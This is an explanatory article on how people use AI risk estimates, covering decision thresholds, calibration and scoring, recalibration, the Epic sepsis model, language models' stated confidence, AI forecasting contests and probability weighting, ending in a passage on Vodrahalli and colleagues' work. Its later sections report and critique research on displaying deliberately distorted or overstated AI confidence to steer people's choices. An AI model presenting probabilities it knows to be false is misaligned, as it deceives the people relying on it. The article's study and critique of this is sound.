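# How people act on AI risk estimates: calibration, source quality and the acceptance of risk

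## What a risk estimate is and when it should change a decision

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a harmful event will happen, or a score that stands for that probability. Statistical models have produced these estimates for decades, and AI systems now give them to doctors who suspect a tumour, banks considering a loan and judges deciding whether to release a defendant. In most of these settings a person still makes the decision, so the value of the estimate depends on its accuracy and on how that person uses it. Research on the subject is spread across weather forecasting, medicine, economics, psychology and computer science, which often use different terms for the same quantity.

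One small example covers most of the ideas. A team has to enter a site that may contain a hazard. It can pay 5 units for protection that removes all harm, or go in unprotected. Going in unprotected costs 50 units if the hazard is there and nothing if it isn't. Before each visit, an AI system gives the team a probability that the hazard is there.

### The decision threshold

If the hazard is present with probability p, the team loses 50p units on average by going in unprotected. With protection, it loses 5 units whether or not the hazard is present. The two losses are equal when p = 5/50 = 10%. This is the team's decision threshold, the probability above which it loses less on average by protecting itself. At 4%, the team loses 2 units on average by going in unprotected, so it should go in without protection. At 30%, it loses 15 units on average, so it should use protection.

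Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century and gives the general rule that if protection costs C and the loss without it is L, protection is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. The ratios he collects from real decisions are mostly low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a machine-learning weather model, uses the rule to measure the value of the model's probabilities to users with different ratios.

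Medicine has its own version, the Pauker–Kassirer threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. At the site, protection saves 45 units when the hazard is present (50 minus 5 for the protection) and wastes 5 when it is absent, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), again 10%. The 9 to 1 ratio also means that the team should accept up to nine needless protections for each one that averts harm.

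A real medical decision has the same threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery when that probability is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A risk can therefore justify action even when it is below 50%. At a site with a 38% risk, the hazard is more likely absent than present, but the expected loss from going in unprotected is still 19 units.

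### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

Suppose that 20% of sites contain the hazard. This is the base rate, the frequency of the event across all similar cases. A team that knew only the base rate would do best to protect every site, at a cost of 5 each, since never protecting would cost an average of 10 per site. Richardson uses the cheaper of these two policies as the baseline for any forecast. A perfect forecast would let the team protect only the 20% of sites that need it, at an average cost of 1 per site. The average cost with any useful system is therefore between 1 and 5.

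Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability occur. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of an overconfident model whose 90% forecasts of rain come true only 70% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish weaker and stronger senses of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average estimate match the base rate. The ordinary sense requires agreement at each stated probability. The strongest requires agreement within every combination of the model's inputs, which they regard as unachievable in practice.

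Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the surgical threshold.

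A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a system estimates a 20% risk at every site, and exactly 20% of the sites contain the hazard. Because 20% is above the 10% threshold, the team pays 5 every time, as it would have done without the system.

Another system sorts the sites into two equal groups and correctly estimates the risk at 2% in one and 38% in the other. Out of 1,000 sites, the 500 in the low-risk group contain 10 hazards and the 500 in the high-risk group contain 190. The team enters the low-risk sites unprotected and loses 10 × 50 = 500 units, or 1 per site. It uses protection at the high-risk sites and loses 5 per site. The average loss over all sites is 3, halfway between the baseline of 5 and the loss of 1 under perfect prediction. Both systems are equally well calibrated, so the whole gain comes from discrimination.

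How much a better system helps also depends on the user. A team whose protection costs 20 units has a threshold of 40% and would never protect under either system, so it gains nothing from the better one. Richardson found that the benefit of real rain forecasts also varied between users. With a yes/no forecast five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 obtained up to 40% of the value of perfect information, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 obtained none. Probability forecasts were useful to a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

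### Scoring the estimates

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. For the system that always gives 20%, the fifth of sites where the event happens score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the rest score 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.16.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take all the cases that received the same estimate p, and let q be the share of them in which the event happened. Their average squared error is

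q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between what the system stated and what happened. Its average over all groups is the reliability term (an unlucky name, since a high value means poor calibration). The average of the second term equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, minus the average squared distance of the group frequencies from b. This gives

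Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate. In the system with groups of 2% and 38%, each group is 0.18 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.18² = 0.0324, reliability error is zero, and the score is 0.16 − 0.0324 = 0.1276. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this decomposition to set a natural minimum standard, that a useful forecast has more resolution than reliability error and so scores better than a constant forecast of the base rate.

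The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its size. It does not measure resolution. Suppose a system sorts the sites into the same two groups but labels them 6% and 30%. The gaps are 4 and 8 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.06. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the ECE depends on how the analyst forms the groups. It also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, which is one reason they prefer a plot of stated against observed frequencies.

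Five systems assess the same sites, half with a 2% risk and half with a 38% risk. If the team takes each estimate at face value, the results are as follows.

| Estimate at the 2% sites | Estimate at the 38% sites | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 5 |
| 2% | 38% | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 3 |
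| 6% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 3 |
| 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 10 |
| 38% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.130 | 0.032 | 0.257 | 12 |

The system with estimates of 6% and 30% is worse calibrated than the constant 20% but leads to better decisions. Dividing the correct estimates by five preserves their ranking, but both now fall below 10%, so the team never protects and does worse than if it had ignored the system. The last row swaps the labels. This leaves resolution unchanged because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, resolution ignores the direction of the relation between estimates and outcomes. The swap does worsen the reliability term and the AUROC.

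A single score cannot replace the loss column either. Richardson shows that the Brier score, rescaled so that the base-rate forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, equals the forecast's average value to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the correct estimates of 2% and 38%, that average is 0.20, but this team obtains 0.50 of the possible saving.

### When miscalibration changes the decision

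Consider only sites where the true risk is 18%. Protection is the right choice there, since going in unprotected leads to an average loss of 9, compared with 5 for protection. The team goes in unprotected if the system estimates 6% and protects if it estimates 30%. Both estimates are wrong by 12 points and worsen the ECE and the Brier score equally, but only the 6% estimate increases the team's average loss, by 4 units per site.

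An error in a risk estimate harms someone who takes the estimate at face value only if the decision threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. The harm is then the loss L times the distance from the threshold to the true probability, here 50 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 4. Overestimates can cross the threshold too. A team that is told the risk is 12% when it is actually 4% pays 5 to avoid an average loss of 2.

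A developer who serves many users does not know their thresholds, and an error that is harmless to one will hurt another. If protection cost 3.5 units, for example, the threshold would be 7%, and the same false 6% would cause a loss of 5.5 units per site. Hu and Wu, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), therefore measure miscalibration by the loss it can cause. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the most that any user, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, could gain by changing the action they take at each stated value. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates the result that justifies this measure, which is that estimates are perfectly calibrated if and only if no one who relies solely on them could gain in this way. Perfect calibration therefore makes it safe to take estimates at face value, but only in a weak sense, because the constant 20%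 is also perfectly calibrated.

The ADNEX model underestimated risk but was still slightly more useful than operating on everyone. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignancies than its estimates implied. At the 10% threshold, it marked 578 women as high risk, 414 of them correctly. Van Calster and colleagues measure usefulness by net benefit, which here is the number of true positives minus one ninth of the false positives, divided by the number of women. The one ninth comes from the 9 to 1 ratio. The model's net benefit is 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for advanced surgery on everyone. The difference is small because nearly half the tumours are malignant, which makes operating on everyone a strong policy at this threshold. They add that miscalibration around the threshold can make a model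 worse than the better of "treat all" and "treat none", as happens with the 0.4% and 7.6% estimates at the site.

### What the threshold rule leaves out

To apply the rule, the team must know both the cost of acting and the loss from an encounter. If it knows only that the loss would be between 25 and 100 units, its threshold lies anywhere from 20% down to 5%, and an estimate of 12% does not settle what to do. The threshold also depends on how well protection works. Richardson's general version divides the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting prevents, so protection that removes only half of a 50-unit loss raises the threshold to 5/25 = 20%. Finally, the probability and the loss must refer to separate things. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe medical cases where the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment should prevent, which leads analysts to count that outcome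 twice. The team would make the same mistake if it multiplied the probability of an injury by a 50-unit loss that was already an average over harmful and harmless encounters.

A second assumption is that the team cares only about its average loss over many visits. It may reasonably consider a loss of 50 more than ten times as bad as a loss of 5, for instance because one loss of 50 would end its work. Richardson handles this by giving the best outcome (no expense) a utility of 1 and the worst (the full loss) a utility of 0. The threshold is then 1 minus the utility of paying for protection. A team indifferent to risk rates paying 5 at 0.90, so its threshold is 10%. A team that is averse to risk might rate it at 0.95, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk.

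A team that buys protection when the stated risk is 6% may be averse to risk, or it may be treating a small probability as larger than it is (probability weighting). Researchers can't tell which from the purchase alone, and this complicates any study of behaviour.

An estimate can also change the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patient may then do badly, which makes the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies and conclude that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment even when its use makes patients worse off.

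### Reliance and trust

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI system's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Over-reliance means following the system when one should not, and under-reliance means not following it when one should.

Much of the research has counted reliance as appropriate when people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, but this standard can count a good decision as a mistake. Suppose the team had planned to use protection, sees a well-founded risk estimate of 4%, goes in unprotected and meets the hazard. By that standard it over-relied, even though going in was the right decision given what anyone could have known, and a 4% risk means that the hazard is expected in one case in 25. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring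 AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by judging decisions on expected payoff. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI system's recommendation when it differs from their own, because when the two agree, it is impossible to tell which one the person followed. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations. A higher level is over-reliance, and a lower level is under-reliance.

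A person can follow an AI system's advice in the right share of cases but choose the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the participants' lost payoff came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. They also followed the advice too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss.

The way a system computes its probabilities can change how people act on them without changing how much trust people report. Nizri and colleagues showed online workers 20 rain forecasts or 20 predictions of loan repayment, and varied how the system computed the probabilities. Workers rated their trust and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that workers trusted a version with random outcomes least.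 The correlation between the stated probabilities and the workers' actions did differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a high correlation shows only that workers followed the probabilities, not whether doing so was wise.

### Doubtful probabilities and doubtful sources

The team can hesitate over a number for two different reasons. One is that the probability itself is uncertain, which economists call ambiguity. A careful survey might show only that a site is equally likely to belong to the 2% group or the 38% group. For a single decision based on average cost, this is the same as a flat 20%, and the team should protect the site, although first checking which group it belongs to would be worth up to 2 units.

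The other reason is doubt about the source. The system may give a risk of 6% when nobody has compared its past estimates with outcomes, or when its data come from another kind of site. If a record exists, the team can use it to recalibrate the estimates. If 18% of the sites given 6% turned out to contain the hazard, the team should read 6% as 18% and protect. A source that is usually wrong can still deserve a response. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* treats the fable as a cost-loss problem and asks whether it is too harsh on the boy. An alarm that is false eight times in ten still signals a 20% risk, which is twice the threshold set by the team's costs.

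Without a track record for the system, the team has to estimate how likely the system is to be sound. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is sound and the risk is 6%, and a 50% chance that the system is worthless and only the base rate of 20% applies. The risk to act on is then 13%, so the team should go in protected even though the system's estimate is below the team's threshold. The team should go in unprotected only if it thinks the system has more than about a 71% chance of being sound.

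## How accurate AI systems' stated probabilities are

The accuracy of a system's stated probability depends on how the system computes it and on whether current cases resemble the ones its developer used. Most systems that give risk estimates are neural networks, language models or scores fitted to past records, and these types tend to err in different ways.

### Where the number comes from

To build a risk score, a developer takes past cases with known outcomes and gives a weight to each feature, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. In logistic regression, a common method, the weighted sum is the log odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A sum of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a sum of −3 means about 5%. The chosen weights are those that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In a plain logistic regression, the average predicted probability then exactly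 equals the share of past cases in which the event occurred, so that average can be wrong only on new cases.

A neural network for yes/no outcomes builds its own features from the raw inputs, using many weights. It usually combines these features into one number, which a sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns into a probability. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −ln(q) over all the training cases, where q is the probability the network gave to what happened. Once the network gets nearly all its training cases right, it can lower this sum further only by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. This makes its probabilities too extreme for cases it has never seen.

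A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, so a developer can read off, for example, the probability it gives the answer "B" to a multiple-choice question. Users normally see instead the confidence that the model states in its reply, in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" or a figure such as "80%". The model generates this statement as text, like the rest of the reply, and it may not match the internal probability or how often the model is right.

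### Changed base rates and wrong labels

A score can overstate risk if the hazard becomes rarer. Suppose a developer fits the site score in a region where 20% of sites contain the hazard, and the team uses it in a region where only 4% do. If hazardous sites look the same in both regions, and so do harmless ones, the correct odds are the stated odds multiplied by (0.04/0.96)/(0.20/0.80), which is one sixth. An estimate of 38% corresponds to odds of 0.613, so the correct odds are 0.102, a probability of 9.3%. The score still ranks the sites equally well, so its AUROC does not change. But the team now gives up 5 units at every high-scoring site to avoid an average loss of 4.6 units.

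Moving a system to a new population can harm calibration more than a change in the base rate does, because the features may no longer predict the outcome as they did in the developer's records. The outcome label can also be wrong from the start. A crime score fitted to arrest records estimates the risk of arrest. It may be perfectly calibrated for arrests but far too low as an estimate of offending for people whose offences the police rarely detect, and checking it against the same records would not reveal the error.

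### The Epic sepsis score

The best-known case from a deployed system is a sepsis score built by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software. Epic developed the score, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The score's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and its calibration was also poor.

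Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. At the alert level under study, the score raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or two thirds. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so an alert less than doubled the risk a doctor would have assumed from the base rate. That many false alerts could be acceptable, because a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a false alert, but the number of missed cases is harder to justify.

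In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. It also made the score less dependent on orders for antibiotics, since a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, re-evaluated the older version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the score distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it only about as well as chance, which suggests that it had been reflecting the doctors' own suspicions.

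### Recalibration

When a system ranks cases well but states the wrong probabilities, a developer can correct them afterwards. This requires cases that have known outcomes and were not used in training.

Platt scaling assumes that one smooth S-shaped curve links the system's output to the true probability. Nizri and colleagues give it as q = σ(as + b), where s is the output and q the corrected probability. The developer chooses a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the held-out cases. When s is the log odds of the stated probability, b moves all the estimates up or down, and a spreads them out if it is above 1 or draws them together if it is below 1.

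The system that stated 0.4% at sites with a 2% risk and 7.6% at sites with a 38% risk gave estimates of −5.52 and −2.50 on the log-odds scale, where the true values are −3.89 and −0.49. The line through these points has slope a = 1.13 and intercept b = 2.33, and it corrects both groups exactly. It also corrects values in between, so a stated 3% becomes 17%, and the team should now use protection.

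Temperature scaling is a simpler variant that divides the log odds by a single number and leaves out the constant b. It suits a network whose only fault is overconfidence. It cannot fix a wrong base rate. Dividing by 5.1 would raise the 7.6% to the correct 38%, but it would also raise the 0.4% to 25%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the stated risk rises, so the curve relating them doesn't have to be S-shaped. Suppose the developer has 100 past sites for each of five stated risk values.

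| Stated risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the hazard, out of 100 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 25 | 31 |
| Recalibrated risk | 4% | 14% | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The procedure starts from the observed frequencies and pools neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. Here the sites rated 10% had more hazards than the sites rated 20%, so it gives both groups the pooled frequency, 28/200 = 14%. It keeps pooling until no value is lower than the one before. This can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. For example, if the three highest-scoring sites all happen to contain the hazard, every later site with a score that high gets 100%.

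Nizri and colleagues tried these methods on a neural network that predicts next-day rain from about ten years of Australian weather records.

| Rain model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.795 | 0.089 | 0.153 |
| Platt scaling | 0.796 | 0.038 | 0.147 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.797 | 0.008 | 0.142 |

Isotonic regression removed more than 90% of the calibration error but hardly changed accuracy, which depends only on whether an estimate is on the correct side of 50%. Recalibration moved few estimates across 50%. Someone who uses a threshold of 10% or 20% might notice a much larger difference, although in the experiment calibration alone barely changed how closely people followed the forecasts. The Brier score fell by only 7%, because most of the remaining score comes from days that the model's estimates do not distinguish.

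The 0.008 is also close to a best case. Nizri and colleagues split the records at random, so the days they used to test the correction came from the same stations and years as the days they used to fit it. The correction will probably work less well in another country or a later decade.

### Confidence in words and figures

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of LLaMA-2, on 284 multiple-choice questions using 49 different prompts. When the models expressed certainty, 47% of their answers were wrong, compared with 68% when they hedged and an expected 75% for random guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would have been badly misled. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to training on human ratings,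 because the raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

AI models can still be badly overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested models on very difficult expert questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1 each answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and every model in the original test had a calibration error above 70 percentage points. The design exaggerates this overconfidence because the test kept only questions that leading models had failed. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

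*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 63%. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was overconfident, with 46% correct and an average confidence of 76%. Shifting each model's confidence by a constant would correct these averages, but it would not make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even GPT-4o was on average only about 5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may well do better.

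### AI forecasters compared with people

Questions about future events are a cleaner test, because nobody knows the answers when forecasters state their probabilities. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a platform where people and AI systems forecast public events. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best of these systems combine several language models with searches for news and data, and they already have paying users. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one developer, Mantic, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios of future regulation.

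Luck plays a large part in who wins a single forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results and adds that AI forecasters are still sometimes overconfident in their reasoning.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the next score was −0.26, again too close to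 0 to show which team was better. Progress was faster than Metaculus (2026) projected in February, when it expected AI systems to pass the professionals by mid-2027.

The professionals still have some advantage. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer. In the spring, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes/no questions (−2.51), the type closest to a risk estimate, but better on questions about quantities (3.47). Both samples were small.

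ForecastBench, the other main comparison, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI in the lead. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that extrapolating from their old results becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. The objection is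 fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

Its other objection, which matters more for hazards, is that an entrant can do well by repeating a market price. On half of the ForecastBench questions, the tournament shows entrants a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, dating from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price shown to entrants. The scale is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so always answering 50% gets about 50.

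| Forecast on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The market price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. ForecastBench's own models lack the search tools that many entrants use, so 51.5 understates what a good system can do alone. But nobody runs a betting market on whether a particular site contains a hazard, and a record built partly on market prices is weak evidence of how well a system would estimate that probability.

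These contests mostly leave out the conditional questions that decisions raise, such as how likely an injury is if the team goes in without protection. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. A new test is under way. Because contest scores reward discrimination as well as calibration, events that a winning system gives a 5% chance may still happen more or less often than 5% of the time.

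### Subgroups and rare hazards

A system can pass every check described so far and still be dangerous for some of its users. Suppose it states a risk of 8% at each of 1,000 sites, and 80 of them contain the hazard. Its calibration error is zero. But the hazard is present at 45 (5%) of the 900 sites that are ordinary buildings and at 35 (35%) of the 100 with flooded basements.

The team's threshold for using protection is 10%, so it goes in unprotected everywhere and loses 80 × 50 = 4,000 units. With separate estimates for the two types of site, it would use protection at the flooded ones and lose 45 × 50 + 100 × 5 = 2,750 units. The extra loss of 1,250 units comes entirely from visits to flooded sites, at 12.5 units per visit. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot help because both types of site have the same stated risk and would get the same corrected risk.

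Evaluators have to compare stated and observed risk separately for each type of site, which is feasible for a few types chosen in advance. But 20 yes/no features produce more than a million combinations, and most of them will contain no past cases, so calibration in the strongest sense is unattainable.

Another reason the usual measures can miss errors about rare, severe hazards is that these errors are small in absolute terms. Suppose an explosion would cost 20,000 units and protection against it still costs 5, so protection is worthwhile above a risk threshold of 0.025%. The system states a risk of 0.01% at every site, but the true risk is 0.1%. Its calibration error is 0.0009, far smaller than the recalibrated rain model's. Yet because the stated risk is below the threshold, the team goes in unprotected and loses an average of 20 units per visit, when protection would have cost 5.

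Detecting this error from a track record takes a long time. Even if the true risk is 0.1% per visit, a team has a 37% chance of making 1,000 visits without an explosion. The team would need about 3,000 visits without one to reject that risk at the usual 5% significance level.

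## How people read a stated probability

An accurate estimate can still lead to a poor decision, because people do not always weigh probabilities correctly. The threshold rule assumes that someone who reads 6% will act as if the risk were 6%. Psychologists have long found that people often don't, and some AI researchers now propose adjusting the number a system displays to compensate.

### Probability weighting

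In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues use the theory's standard formula for the weight w(p) that people give to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and smaller values of γ mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues use 0.71, a value that other researchers had fitted to American respondents in an international survey. For a stated 10%, 0.1^0.71 is 0.195 and 0.9^0.71 is 0.928. Their sum is 1.123, and raising it to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.177. The weight is therefore 0.195/1.177, or about 17%.

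| Stated probability | 2% | 6% | 10% | 38% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with γ = 0.71 | 6% | 12% | 17% | 38% | 46% | 79% | 95% |

If the team with a threshold of 10% weighs a stated 6% as 12%, it pays 5 for protection that avoids an average loss of 3. It makes the same mistake at every stated risk between about 4.5% and 10%, as though its threshold were 4.5%. At sites with stated risks of 2% and 38%, weighting doesn't change the team's decision, because it moves neither number across the threshold.

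Weighting can also lead people to take too much risk. If protection cost 40 units, the threshold would be 80%, and the team would treat a stated 85% as 73%. It would go in unprotected and lose 42.5 units on average, more than the cost of protection. These figures assume that the team weighs losses in proportion to their size, which prospect theory also disputes.

### Correcting the displayed number

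If people treat 4.5% as though it were 10%, a developer who wants them to act on a 10% risk could display 4.5%. Nizri and colleagues tested this idea in their experiment with rain forecasts and loan predictions, in which 150 workers did the rain task and 175 the loan task. Each worker saw one of five versions of the predictions:

- the neural network's raw probabilities
- the probabilities after recalibration
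- the raw probabilities with the correction for weighting
- the recalibrated probabilities with the correction
- the same kind of numbers as in the previous version, but with random outcomes.

Each version of the rain task had 30 workers, and each version of the loan task had 35. In the loan task, workers gave a first approval rating from the borrower's details alone and could revise it after seeing the prediction. In both tasks, workers saw the outcome after each case.

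Calibration alone barely changed how closely workers followed the predictions, which rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Adding the correction to the recalibrated predictions raised the average correlation between predictions and actions. This correlation was significantly higher than with every other version in the rain task. The same was true in the loan task, except that the advantage over the corrected raw predictions was not significant. Correcting the raw predictions helped in the rain task but hardly at all in the loan task. Workers followed similar numbers less closely when the outcomes were random, so the displayed numbers cannot explain the whole effect.

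This is some evidence for the correction, but it doesn't show that the workers weighted probabilities as the formula assumes. The correction pushes most estimates towards 0 or 1, and people may respond more consistently to extreme numbers. Testing another way of exaggerating the estimates would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Nizri and colleagues did not do this.

The correction also misleads anyone who takes the number literally, so one γ cannot suit both a team that does this and a team that overweights small risks. Inverting the weighting function numerically turns a true 10% into a displayed 4.5%, and every true risk between 10% and about 17% appears as less than 10%. At a site with a true risk of 15%, the system would display 8.6%, and a team that believed this figure would go in unprotected and lose 7.5 units on average instead of 5.

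The weighting function has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation. It works well at 10%, but it turns a true 90% into 99.8%, while the exact inverse gives 97%. Above about 91%, the formula as published gives slightly more than 100%. The error matters most for someone with a high threshold, who needs to know whether a near-certain event might not happen.

Closer tracking also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The rain task gave no costs for cancelling or getting wet, so we can't tell which ratings were right. In the loan task, a rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, while a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 did the reverse. At a 70% chance of repayment, a 5 earned 4 cents on average and a 4 earned 2 cents. Workers would therefore have earned most by giving a 5 whenever repayment was more likely than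 not and a 1 otherwise. Someone whose ratings rose smoothly from 1 to 5 with the probability could have had a higher correlation but earned less.

Most workers' choices seem to have been far from the best strategy. The recalibrated model was right about 81% of the time, so a worker who followed it in this way could expect about $1.20 over 20 loans. The average bonus was $0.31, although this includes workers who saw random outcomes and had nothing useful to follow.

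### Deliberately overstated confidence

An earlier experiment did measure whether people gave correct answers more often. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to choose between two answers about a painting's period, the city in a photograph, a person's income or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants placed a marker on a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their marker. The "AI" answer was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time.

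People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of when people moved and how far, and used it to choose a new display formula. If A is the log odds of the AI's answer, the formula keeps the answer itself but displays a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−(α|A| + β))).

The number α controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises, and β sets its minimum. With β = 1, for example, the AI never appears less than 73% confident. Choosing α and β to maximise the predicted quality of people's final answers produced an AI that looked more confident than it should.

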